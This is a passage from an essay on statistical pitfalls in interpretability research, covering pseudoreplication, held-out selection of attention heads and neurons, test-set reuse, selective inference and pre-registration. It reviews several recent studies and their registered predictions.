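The first step guards against pseudoreplication, which Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, defines as treating observations as independent when they are not. He found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Researchers can easily make the same error with prompts made from templates. Suppose a researcher writes 100 sentences from each of 15 templates, and the effects in two sentences from the same template have a correlation of 0.2. The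 variance of the average effect is then 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8 times what it would be for independent sentences, so the 1,500 sentences give an estimate only about as precise as 72 independent sentences would.

A random split of those sentences would put every template in both parts, so a head that responds to a quirk of one template could pass both selection and the held-out test. Putting eight templates in one part and seven in the other prevents this. It also makes clear that the test uses seven templates, and that writing more templates would help more than generating more sentences.

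Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used a careful version of the procedure to study the name task during training. Early on, Pythia models prefer the repeated name to the correct one, and the official 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 31.7% of the time at its lowest point. Dahiya and Blondin suspected that some heads were copying the repeated name. They replaced each head's output in turn on one set of prompts and kept the heads whose replacement helped, 21 of the 144 in that model. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts and then froze the selection.

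They divided the remaining names and templates into two non-overlapping groups. They used one group to calculate the average outputs that replaced those of the chosen heads, and the other to measure the effect. The replacement moved the logit gap towards the correct name by between 0.18 and 0.80 in all four models. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling templates first and then sentences within each template, and all four intervals excluded zero. Under a stricter measure, which also required the correct name to gain on an unrelated third name, only two of the four intervals excluded zero.

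Choosing the training step with the lowest accuracy is also a selection, so Dahiya and Blondin chose it with one set of names and checked it with another. Both sets gave the same step.

### A screen of 144 heads

Suppose that 4 of the 144 heads really contribute to a task, and that a test on either part of the data has 80% power at the 0.05 level. The table gives the average number of heads that pass under four plans:

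| Plan | Real heads | False heads | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part only, at 0.05 | 3.2 | 7 | 69% |
| First part at 0.05, then second part at 0.05 | 2.6 | 0.35 | 12% |
| First part at 0.05, then second part at 0.005 | 1.6 | 0.035 | 2% |
| Both parts pooled, one test per head, Bonferroni for 144 | 2.6 | 0.05 | 2% |

On average, 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 real heads and 140 × 0.05 = 7 false ones pass in the first part. If the researcher retested these ten heads on the same data, all would pass again. On independent data, the real heads pass 80% of the time and the false ones 5% of the time. Even so, there is a 30% chance that at least one false head survives both tests. To claim that every head on the final list is real, the researcher also needs to correct for multiple comparisons in the second part, using a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 for about ten heads.

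In the last row, one corrected test on all the data finds as many real heads as the uncorrected two-stage test, with a seventh as many false ones, so splitting is not the most powerful use of the data. But the correction works only if the researcher can count the tests. A researcher who tried several metrics and ablation methods before settling on one may have lost count, and testing on held-out data accounts for those choices too. Held-out data also gives an unbiased estimate of each head's effect if the researcher reports every frozen head, not just those that pass the second test.

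Splitting the data does not remove a confound that both parts share. Suppose the claim is that certain heads detect the repeated name, but the correct name comes first in every template, as "Mary" does in "When Mary and John went to the store". Six of the 140 other heads might instead track which name came first. If the test detects these six as easily as it detects real heads, 3.8 of them will pass both parts on average, compared with 2.6 real heads. They would pass again on more sentences with the same name order. The researcher has to change the prompts, as Dahiya and Blondin did by using both name orders with every template.

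### Five heads that replicated

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied the procedure to GPT-2 small. The task was to complete a repeated sequence of four common words. Huang generated 200 sequences and used half to select heads. Each head's score was the drop in the log-probability of the right word, in nats, when Huang set that head's output to zero. Huang then used the other half to test the five heads with the largest drops.

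The five heads easily passed the held-out test. The rankings of all 144 heads in the two halves had a correlation of 0.974. In the held-out half, zeroing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474), which reduces its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind had an average drop as large as that of the chosen five.

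Huang then tested whether the effect was specific to copying by subtracting the average effect on simple addition from the average effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so zeroing one of these heads also worsened performance on addition by about 0.27 nats. The middle 90% of random sets scored between −0.130 and 0.163, so the chosen heads were not clearly more specific than random ones (p = 0.078). Huang had committed to reporting a single larger run with 500 examples per task, which gave a difference of only 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the heads selected by the same method passed the test, with a specificity of 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

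Huang concludes only that the five GPT-2 heads have a replicable effect on copying, not that they carry it out. Four of them are in the first two layers, where an ablation may well disrupt processing that many tasks need. However, the specificity test is rough because it used only one comparison task, addition. GPT-2 also answered 99.5% of the copying questions correctly and none of the addition questions, so a change of 0.1 nats may not mean the same thing in both tasks.

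The correlation of 0.974 mainly shows that 100 sequences are enough to rank the heads for this template, because both halves used the same template and the same pool of words. It provides little evidence about copying in ordinary text.

### Choosing where and how hard to steer

Settings, like components, should be tested on data that wasn't used to choose them. To steer a model, a researcher adds a direction to its activations, such as one that makes it write about Paris, and has to choose a layer and a strength. Choosing the settings that work best on a set of concepts and then reporting results on those same concepts would be circular. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) split 24 concepts into four groups and scored each group using the layer and strength chosen on the other three. A concept passed if adding its direction made the model favour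 its words over those of a control concept, adding the control's direction did the reverse, and adding random directions did neither.

Held-out selection does not always lower the score. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, between 25% and 88% of concepts passed when the layer and strength were fixed by hand. Between 71% and 100% passed when each model's settings were chosen on other concepts. The hand-picked layer was two thirds of the way through each model, while the layer chosen on other concepts was always about four fifths of the way through. The two sets of rates are not strictly comparable because the second analysis also used more concepts.

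The fixed setting had made steering seem to collapse in the larger models. With held-out settings, Wu and colleagues found no clear trend with size, although their confidence interval does not rule out a moderate increase.

For single neurons, scores fell on held-out data, which is the more familiar result. Wu and colleagues scored the most selective neurons for each concept by *d*′, the gap between a neuron's average responses to that concept and to others, in standard deviations. In one representative model, *d*′ was about 6 on the data used to choose the neurons and about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the score on new data was lower than that of neurons chosen for made-up concepts.

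### Reusing the test set

Held-out data no longer provides an independent test once its results influence the analysis. Suppose a circuit fails on the test prompts, so the researcher changes a head and tries again on the same prompts. If there is no real effect, at least one of 20 independent attempts will probably pass at the 0.05 level, and the best z-score will average about 1.9. Every statement in the final write-up can still be true, because the last circuit did pass on prompts that the researcher had not used to find the first one.

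This can easily happen even to researchers who know about the problem, as it did in *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They looked for neurons that help language models choose true answers in TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions about common misconceptions and similar topics. Citing Vul and colleagues, they selected neurons on half of the data and ran significance tests on the other half. But they then used TruthfulQA again to measure the effect of suppressing those neurons, apparently without setting any questions aside. They had also tuned one selection threshold by hand for each model, noting that some values left too few neurons for suppression to have much effect and others damaged the model's ability to follow instructions.

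Suppressing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy in all six models, in one case from 62% to 43%, while suppressing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. This is evidence that the neurons matter, but the size of the drop is probably inflated. The significance test compared ten runs that differed in the order of the answers, so it does not measure how much the result would vary with other questions.

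In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse a test set more safely. A program holds the test data, and the researcher can only request scores from it. For each request, the program compares the scores on the training and test data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals very little about the test data. If they differ by more than a randomized threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added. Researchers can make a great many requests this way, as long as only a limited number reveal overfitting.

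When a program generates the prompts, generating a new test set for each attempt is simpler. The reusable version helps more with fixed collections such as TruthfulQA, where new questions take human work.

### A test set too much like the first

Even an untouched test set can be too similar to the data used for selection. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated particular neurons in BERT. A neuron's top sentences in one data set often shared an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another data set could share a different one. Testing on held-out sentences from the first data set would probably have confirmed the first theme, however carefully the researchers had split the data.

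*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports a similar gap for attention heads. The model needed certain heads for a task, their activations contained the relevant information, and repairing them within the same prompt restored the behaviour. These properties did not guarantee that the heads' activations would transfer the computation to a different prompt. An activation from another prompt can change the output because it carries that prompt's answer or context, so the study adds controls in which the two prompts share an answer or a computation.

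Li and colleagues also tested their neurons on two other question sets, and suppressing them lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons. This is better evidence of generality than another sample from TruthfulQA, but they reported no comparison with random neurons. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, fell from 51% to 28%, which is close to guessing. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, the same model lost less than one percentage point. If the neurons encoded truthfulness in general, one would expect more similar losses. Suppressing them may instead have impaired something the model needs for MMLU.

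Testing on new prompts also still tests the same network. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that most circuit studies examine one model, and often one checkpoint of it. It cites Rivière and Trott, who found that the layers containing the most important heads for telling word senses apart varied with the random seed used in training. For a claim about a whole type of model, the independent unit is a training run, so testing one trained model on a thousand new templates still gives a sample size of one. Dahiya and Blondin checked nine further training runs of the 160-million-parameter model and found the early preference for the repeated name in all nine, which replicates the behaviour but not the role of any particular head.

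### Replicating the wrong claim

A result can also replicate and still not mean what the researcher claims. Huang found an example in an existing program for ablating heads. Each GPT-2 layer places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The program set a slice of the numbers to zero after the mixing instead of before, so it removed part of the combined output of all the heads, although the ablation was labeled as that of a single head.

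The effects measured this way correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. Since the program makes the same mistake on every input, its ranking would probably have been stable on held-out data too. Huang's tests catch the error by checking directly that the ablation changes the intended head's output and nothing else.

The rule for selecting components can also determine the conclusion. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the size of a number. In each of the 17 models they tested, the best neuron's activity had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.98 with the number on held-out data. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation, they found only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily with the number, because neurons that are most active for numbers in the middle of the range have a low linear correlation. When they used a rule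 that allowed for either pattern, they found neurons of the second type in every model. A researcher who used only the first rule could have replicated the finding of steady neurons any number of times and wrongly concluded that models have no other type.

Sometimes the replicated result is something researchers already knew. Rubinov (2023) estimates in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* that this kind of circular reasoning affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade. He recommends building the known facts into a benchmark model and testing whether the proposed discovery adds anything to it. For a claim about heads that copy names, the benchmark might include the known tendency of some heads to attend to any repeated word.

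### When the data cannot be split

When a claim concerns a single input, there is no second sample to test it on. Researchers can instead use selective inference, which compares the result only with data that would have led to the same selection.

Suppose a researcher tests a head only if its z-score is above 2, and one head scores 2.6. The ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.0047. But a head that does nothing has a 0.0228 probability of scoring above 2, so the selective p-value, which accounts for testing only heads above that threshold, is 0.0047/0.0228, or about 0.20. The result is therefore unremarkable. With a z-score of 4, the selective p-value would be about 0.001, so a strong effect can still be significant.

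*Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that contributed most to a network's output. The network classified one-second recordings of electrical activity from 28 sensors on the scalp by whether the person had just seen a target image. Each tenth of a second from each sensor was a node in a graph. The test compares the average signal in the nodes that the map scores above 0.7 with the average in those scored at 0.3 or below.

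Noise that makes some nodes stand out can also make the saliency map select them, so an ordinary test would be circular. Nishino and colleagues therefore vary the recording along a single line that changes only the difference between the two groups. They find every stretch of the line where the map would still select exactly the same nodes. The selective p-value is the probability, within those stretches, of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference is zero. The search is exact because the network is piecewise linear, so each node's saliency follows a series of straight segments along the line.

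They measured error rates on graphs of pure noise with 32 to 256 nodes, using 1,000 graphs for each combination of settings. The selective test produced false positives at the intended rate of 5%, while the ordinary test exceeded it. A Bonferroni correction for every possible selection produced almost no false positives, but it had much less power than the selective test to detect real differences. Each node can be salient, non-salient or neither, so with 256 nodes the correction must account for 3^256 selections, a number with 123 digits.

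The method assumes that each recording is a true signal plus normally distributed noise, although the error rate stayed close to 5% in simulations with other kinds of noise. This assumption is reasonable for electrical recordings, but the words in a prompt have no obvious equivalent to signal and noise. The calculation is also harder for networks that are not piecewise linear, and Nishino and colleagues name graph transformers as a difficult case.

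The test's null hypothesis is about the recording, not the network. Its guarantee holds no matter how badly the network was trained, so a small p-value shows that the marked parts of the recording differ from the unmarked parts, but not that the network relied on that difference.

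## Pre-registering the test

Held-out data gives a fair test only if the researcher fixed the analysis before looking at the data. Readers can't tell this from a finished paper, because a plan written after the results can look exactly like one written before. Pre-registration addresses this by having the researcher make a dated record of the hypotheses, analyses and pass marks before seeing the test data.

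### What the plan has to fix

Suppose a researcher has found four attention heads that seem to tell GPT-2 small which name has occurred twice, and wants to test them on new sentences. A short registration might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The four heads in the attached list carry the identity of the repeated name to the last token |
| Model | GPT-2 small, with a link to the exact weights |
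| Data split | Templates 1 to 8 served to choose the heads; templates 9 to 15, which nobody has run, will decide |
| Components | The four heads, at the last token only |
| Statistic | Average fall in the logit gap when the heads' outputs come from the same sentence with the other name repeated |
| Null model | 999 random sets of four heads from the same layers |
| Exclusions | Drop any name that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, before the first run |
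| Pass mark | The 95% confidence interval for the fall is entirely above 1 logit, and at most nine random sets do as well |
| Refutation | The interval is entirely below 1 logit, or at least 100 random sets do as well |
| Any other result | Inconclusive |
| Instrument checks | Replacing all 144 heads must reproduce the model's output on the other sentence; replacing one head must change its layer's output by exactly that head's contribution |
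| If a check fails | No verdict until the researcher has repaired the program and registered a dated amendment |

Nine random sets out of 999 correspond to a p-value of 0.01. The first instrument check works because both sentences end with the same token, so information about the names can reach the last position only through the heads. The second check is needed because the faulty ablation program Huang found would have passed the first. Replacing every slice of a layer's mixed output also replaces the whole output, even though no slice belongs to a single head.

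The pass mark and the refutation condition should together give every possible result a verdict. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) measured holonomy, a sign of local curvature that is roughly how far a pair of axes turns when carried around a small loop in the activations. Richards predicted at least 25% more holonomy in planes spanned by two active SAE features than in planes spanned by one active and one inactive feature. The verdict would be "corroborated" if the whole confidence interval was above 25%, "falsified" if the whole interval was below 25%, "inconclusive" if the interval included 25%, and "undefined" if the two kinds of plane were too different to compare.

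The active planes had about 25% less holonomy (interval 14% to 36% less), which clearly falsified the prediction under the rule. Richards also calls the result a material reversal, but the rule set no threshold for that. The equivalent threshold in the other direction is a 20% reduction, which is inside the interval, so the claim of a material reversal would be inconclusive by the study's own standard.

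Deciding in advance how to treat failed instrument checks can mean giving up a favourable result. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied a small language model that learns to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and later in training goes back to "he". They tested whether they could destroy the rule it had learned by changing "she" to "he" after girls' names in the training text, at three different rates. At the middle rate the rule disappeared in all three runs, as predicted. But in two of those runs the model also lost two unrelated skills. Li and Sreedhar had decided in advance that such damage would void the result, so they recorded the prediction as unscorable.

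Without such a rule, a researcher can blame the test when a result is disappointing and trust it when the result is good. Shalev Merin's mixture test, for instance, failed its positive control, so revising it was right, but the same revision after an unwelcome result would have been much harder to defend.

### Proving that the plan came first

Researchers mainly use three kinds of record, and they provide very different evidence about timing:

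| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | The plan existed on a date that an outside body recorded | Whether the researcher had already seen the data |
| Commit in the researcher's own repository | The order of changes, according to the researcher's files | Whether the researcher altered the dates or rebuilt the history |
| File hash | The file is identical to the one the researcher hashed | When the researcher wrote it |

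A registry such as the Open Science Framework keeps its own copy of the plan, which the researcher can't change afterwards. A researcher can also record the plan in Git, a program that tracks changes to files and stores each saved version as a commit. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents and the previous commit, so changing an old commit changes the identifier of every later one. But the dates come from the researcher's computer, and the researcher can rebuild the whole chain of commits before publishing it. Publishing each commit as it is made gives better evidence, because other people and websites may keep copies.

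A hash is a short string computed from a file. Even a tiny change to the file gives a different string, but the string doesn't record when the file was written. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) examines how much less data a network needs if its design respects a symmetry of the task. Adly published a hash of the configuration, but states that it shows only that the configuration matches the data, not that it came first. For this reason, and because the main estimator changed after a first look at the results, Adly calls the study exploratory. Researchers can show that a plan existed by a certain date if they post its hash somewhere with an independent date before running the test. This also keeps the plan private until the results are ready.

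An independent date on a plan is useful only if it comes before the measurements. Richards deposited the record of the holonomy study in Zenodo, a public archive that dates its deposits. The deposit contains both the plan and the measurements, so its date doesn't show which came first.

None of these records proves that the researcher had not already run the test. In medicine this is a small problem, because nobody can secretly complete a five-year trial before registering it. In interpretability, running the test may take less time than writing the plan, so a researcher could run an experiment and then register a matching prediction the same day. One of Li and Sreedhar's training runs takes about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, and Adly's full grid of 5,600 runs takes about 90 minutes.

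Some researchers therefore restrict their own access to the data. For two of the three studies in *Readable Is Not Steerable* by Modgil (2026), the program opened the test data only if the researcher had committed the registration and left it unmodified. Modgil also recorded a hash of every trained network before testing it. These steps protect well against carelessness, but Modgil controls the program and could get around it. Li and Sreedhar trained further models with three new random seeds, registered two predictions about them and have not yet looked at the results.

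A more convincing method is to make the test depend on something that nobody knows at registration. A researcher could promise to generate the test prompts with random seeds taken from next week's lottery numbers, or to test the claim on a model that another company has not yet released. Running the test before registering would then help the researcher little, provided that the plan's date is independently recorded.

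### Six registered studies

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have only recently started to keep this kind of score. Mahale registered the grid of GPT-2 circuits and Chen registered one test of explanation scores, but six other studies from 2026 made registered predictions central to their argument. Li and Sreedhar, Richards, and Modgil each wrote one. The other three are *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), on what goes wrong when researchers merge two fine-tuned models; *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026), on where language models write wrong plus and minus signs; and *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), on what makes a chatbot correct a wrong answer.

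| Study | Authors | Passed | Failed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Sreedhar | 2 | 22 | 12 | 8 unscorable |
| Zhu (the 14 original predictions) | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 split |
| Richards | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 undefined |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 3 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| Modgil (verdicts on three studies) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 partially supported |
| Tran (two replications) | 1 | Every repair rate below the preset 15% | None | The automated judge missed its validation mark |

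Li and Sreedhar presented their paper at a workshop of a major machine learning conference, and the other five papers appear to be unreviewed. All except Tran say they kept their registrations in their own version-controlled files or logs, so readers mostly have to trust the authors' dates. However, every study reports failures that its authors could easily have left out.

Which predictions failed matters more than how many. The counts are not comparable, because some predictions are bold and others are almost certain to pass. One of Zhu's seven successes was that the numerical checks on the software would all pass. The counts are also sometimes inconsistent. Li and Sreedhar's summary lists 13 predictions for their two main experiments on editing the training text, of which six passed, but an appendix lists 12, of which five passed.

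Li and Sreedhar's model followed the pronoun rule on 94% of test items by step 925 of training on web text, but on almost none by step 3,500, although the text still contained evidence for the rule. They proposed that a rule survives if the training text supports it often enough. All four predictions for their main grid of training runs passed, as did all three scorable predictions about destroying the rule. But when they added supporting sentences to the web text, up to three times as often as in the stories that normally sustain the rule, the rule did not recover. Three of the six scorable predictions in that experiment failed, and the result met a condition they had set in advance for refuting the claim. Both predictions about where the boundary between surviving and disappearing rules would lie also failed. One other prediction missed by 0.008, and they counted it as a failure.

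The registration shows that the asymmetry between destroying and restoring a rule was a surprise. Without it, the failed recovery could easily have been presented as something the theory had implied all along. Because the asymmetry was a surprise, it needs its own confirmatory test. Li and Sreedhar began one by registering an amendment, in which they added all the supporting sentences either before or after the point where the rule normally collapses. Neither schedule brought the rule back, but Li and Sreedhar had predicted this only for the late one.

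Zhu's main conclusion also came from failed predictions. Merging adds together the weight changes from two fine-tuned models, and sometimes the merged model collapses, meaning it can no longer do its tasks. Researchers often measure the interference inside such a model, which is the part of its activations that is not the sum of the two separate changes. Zhu removed all of this interference from collapsed models. Every registered test of whether this would repair the collapse failed, which is good evidence that the interference was not causing it. These tests are among 81 predictions, including the 14 in the table, that Zhu says were fixed before their data existed.

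Zhu also gave most of the 14 predictions a probability in advance, so readers can judge how surprising each result was. Ten of these probabilities were numerical, averaging 60%. Five of those ten predictions held, four failed and one was split, so Zhu was only slightly overconfident, as far as ten predictions can show. One failure led to a new prediction. Zhu had expected that putting a prompt inside an instruction template would reduce the interference each layer generates, but the template increased it. Before running the next experiment, Zhu predicted that removing interference would still affect the output much less with the template than without it. The effect was about 13 times smaller with the template. However, the second experiment reused the same 60 coding prompts, so they were not an independent sample.

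Agarwal and colleagues divided their data most clearly, using 1,000 worked solutions to choose the layers, a direction in the activations and the pass marks, and then 2,253 new ones for the causal tests. Across five models and two kinds of mathematics problem, the preference for the wrong sign usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. Subtracting the chosen direction switched the model to the correct sign on 13 of 14 held-out errors of one type in Llama-3.3-70B but on almost none in Phi-4, although the decision appeared equally late in both models. A researcher who had tested only the Llama model might have concluded that finding the right layers is enough to control the behaviour. Llama's 93% success rate is also uncertain, because 14 errors are too few to rule out a true rate as low as 66%.

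Modgil tested whether networks trained to predict the movement of a fluid organise their activations around physical quantities. In the first study, the trained network did not meet the criteria for doing this better than an untrained one. Probes recovered several of the quantities more accurately from a network trained on invented, non-physical dynamics. In the second study, one physical quantity was prominent in the activations of networks trained to draw the flow. Modgil predicted that it would be less prominent under a different training method, but the reduction was large enough in only one of two comparisons. In the third study, Modgil looked for directions that control one property of the flow without affecting others. Modgil found a direction for one property, the spectral shape, in three of five new networks, but had required four.

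Tran registered tests to replicate a behavioural result. In the first experiment, a model had given a wrong answer to 81 questions and repeated it when asked again. Asking more times corrected two of the 81 answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. Tran then predicted that in new samples from four models, no message without an answer in it would correct more than 15% of such errors, and none did. Tran also planned to have a language model judge the answers, but it fell short of the registered validation threshold, so Tran kept the original word-matching method as the main measure.

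### Comparing exploratory and confirmatory effects

If selection inflates exploratory results, effects should shrink in the registered test. The six studies give little evidence on whether they do. Tran's correction rates stayed under the predicted ceiling of 15%, but a ceiling is a coarse measure of shrinkage. Agarwal and colleagues generally combine discovery and held-out cases in their figures. Richards used pilot data to plan the sample size, not to estimate the effect. Li and Sreedhar have not yet looked at the results from their reserved seeds.

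Two other results did shrink. In the larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, the measure of how specific the five GPT-2 heads were to copying fell by 60%. Adly first estimated that doubling the size of the symmetry group multiplies the data saving by 2^1.28, slightly above the predicted factor of two. With new random seeds, the exponent ranged from 0.96 to 0.14 as the required accuracy rose from 70% to 85%. A separate run that varied the amount of training data in finer steps gave an exponent of −0.82, with a confidence interval from −4.82 to 1.71. A negative exponent means that the data saving shrinks as the group grows. The interval includes 1.28, so this run does not contradict the first estimate, and Adly's repeats were not confirmatory tests. Two cases are far too few to estimate how much interpretability results usually shrink.

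### Does pre-registration prevent false findings?

Nobody appears to have compared registered with unregistered claims in interpretability. A good comparison would have an independent team retest a sample of each with new prompts and newly trained models. In the five studies above with countable outcomes, 52 of 91 predictions (57%) were fully met, but this rate can't replace such a comparison because there is no equivalent figure for unregistered papers, whose authors rarely list what they expected.

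The best-known evidence comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard papers and 71 Registered Reports. As mentioned earlier, 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports had positive results. The figure for standard papers is implausibly high. Even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would need 96% power to reach it, and most psychology studies have much less. Many negative results must therefore be missing from the standard literature, or many of its positive results must be false.

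The share of the gap due to pre-registration is harder to determine. Over half of the Registered Reports were replications, which researchers often run because they doubt the original result. But only about half of the non-replications had positive results, so the high share of replications explains only a small part of the gap. Researchers may also use this format to test riskier hypotheses, which would explain some of the rest.

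The larger problem is that a Registered Report combines two safeguards. Reviewers approve the plan before the results exist, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. The commitment to publish could account for most of the gap, in which case pre-registration alone would achieve much less. Committing a plan to the researcher's own repository provides neither safeguard. Modgil used a lighter procedure without prior review, but mentions that in 2020 and 2021 the NeurIPS machine learning conference piloted reviewing submissions before they had results.

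In 2023, Protzko and colleagues' *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* seemed to provide a more direct test. It reported on four laboratories that had discovered 16 new effects, confirmed them in large pre-registered studies, and replicated one another's findings. On average, the effects in the replications were 97% as large as in the confirmatory studies. The paper attributed this success to rigorous methods, including pre-registration.

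The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the authors had not pre-registered the analyses behind its main claim, although they said in the article that they had, and because they had selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The retraction removes what had looked like the most direct evidence for pre-registration, but it does not show that the 16 effects are false or that pre-registration doesn't work. Even without these problems, the study could not have isolated the effect of pre-registration, because it had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way.

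The argument for pre-registration in interpretability is therefore mainly statistical. Fixing one test in advance rules out the flexible choices that produced so many false positives in Simmons and colleagues' simulations. This argument is strong, but it applies only if the test is valid and the researcher follows the plan.

### What a registration cannot prevent

Pre-registration is evidence that a researcher did not choose the null to fit the result, but it does not show that the null was well chosen. In Richards's pre-registered test, the active planes used the two most strongly active SAE features that passed a geometric check, while each comparison plane paired an active feature with a randomly chosen inactive one. The two kinds of plane therefore differed in how many of their features were active and how strongly, as well as in any relation to meaning. Richards acknowledges that the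 study cannot separate these explanations. In a later check, differences in how much the axes stretched and sheared around the loop accounted for 40% of the variation in the gap between the planes.

Some faults in a plan are easy to find before registering it. Richards had planned to measure how unusual each point was with the Mahalanobis distance. This requires a reliable estimate of how all 2,304 dimensions vary together, and 390 activations are too few to give one, so Richards had to use a weaker measure. A dry run on random numbers would have revealed the problem. Richards caught another mistake, a variance measured at the wrong point in the network, and corrected the plan before collecting the main data.

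Pilots like these are useful, but a registration doesn't reveal the ones a researcher leaves out. A researcher could try 20 sets of heads, find one that passes and then register a prediction about it. The test of that prediction would be fair only on new prompts. Researchers should therefore report every earlier run on data that resembles the test set. Zhu, for example, discloses that six of the predictions were written after two pilot runs but before the main 1,296 runs.

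A vague pass mark lets the researcher decide later what counts as success. In their experiment on a second grammatical rule, Li and Sreedhar predicted that unrelated skills would stay "within noise" of their original level. They defined this as within 0.05 only at the scoring stage, though before computing the verdict. The scores hardly moved, so another reasonable definition would probably have given the same answer, but in other experiments the choice of definition will sometimes change the result.

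Adly's plan had a more serious gap. One of its three main comparisons required an estimate of how much data each type of network needed to reach 80% accuracy. Networks trained on rotated copies of the inputs, but without a built-in symmetry, never reached that level on most of the tasks, so the comparison was impossible. Adly nevertheless calls their failure the strongest possible confirmation of the prediction. It would have been safer to report the comparison as not computable, since the same networks matched the symmetric networks exactly when Adly later let them average their answers over rotated inputs during testing.

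Even a precise pass mark can be too easy or too hard. Tran required the observed correction rate to be below 15%, but didn't require the whole confidence interval to be. One of the four samples had 61 questions, and a sample of that size would pass more than half the time even if the true rate were exactly 15%. Tran later tested about 300 questions per model, and the intervals then excluded 15% for every kind of message except one. Modgil's requirement of four networks out of five can be too hard, because a method that works on 80% of networks would fail it about a quarter of the time. Researchers can find such problems by simulating the test before they register it.

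Finally, a researcher can register many studies and publish only the successful ones. Among 20 tests of mechanisms that don't exist, at least one will probably pass by chance, and it will have a genuine registration. This is easier to detect in a public registry, where other people can look for registered studies that were never published. They can't do that if the researcher uses a private repository and opens it only after a success. The six studies above report many failures, but nobody knows how many similar studies remain unpublished.

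### The objection from exploration

Many researchers would say that pre-registration does not suit interpretability because most of the work is exploratory. Before looking inside a network, they often don't know which components matter or even what kind of mechanism to expect. Measurements also fail in unexpected ways, and a plan written too early may commit them to a test that no longer makes sense. I think this objection is partly right. Modgil observed through exploration that a direction can allow almost perfect prediction of a property, yet moving it can have no effect on that property. A registered test of the original hypothesis might never have led to this observation.

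Pre-registration applies only to confirmatory claims. A researcher can explore freely, report the findings as exploratory, and register a plan only when claiming that a particular mechanism produces a behaviour. Modgil labels every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. A post hoc analysis is one the researcher chose after seeing the results it concerns. If a measurement breaks, the researcher can register a dated amendment before collecting more data. Collecting more data usually takes little time when a program can generate new prompts. All the training in Li and Sreedhar's study, including the models they have not yet examined, took about 36 hours on one graphics processor.

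The reply is weaker when a confirmatory test would be expensive. Testing a claim about how training produces a mechanism in a very large model might require training the model again, which few organisations can afford. Researchers can sometimes test a narrower claim instead, for example that the mechanism is present in the existing model and responds to new prompts as predicted. They should then still label the broader claim as exploratory in the title and abstract, where most readers will see it.
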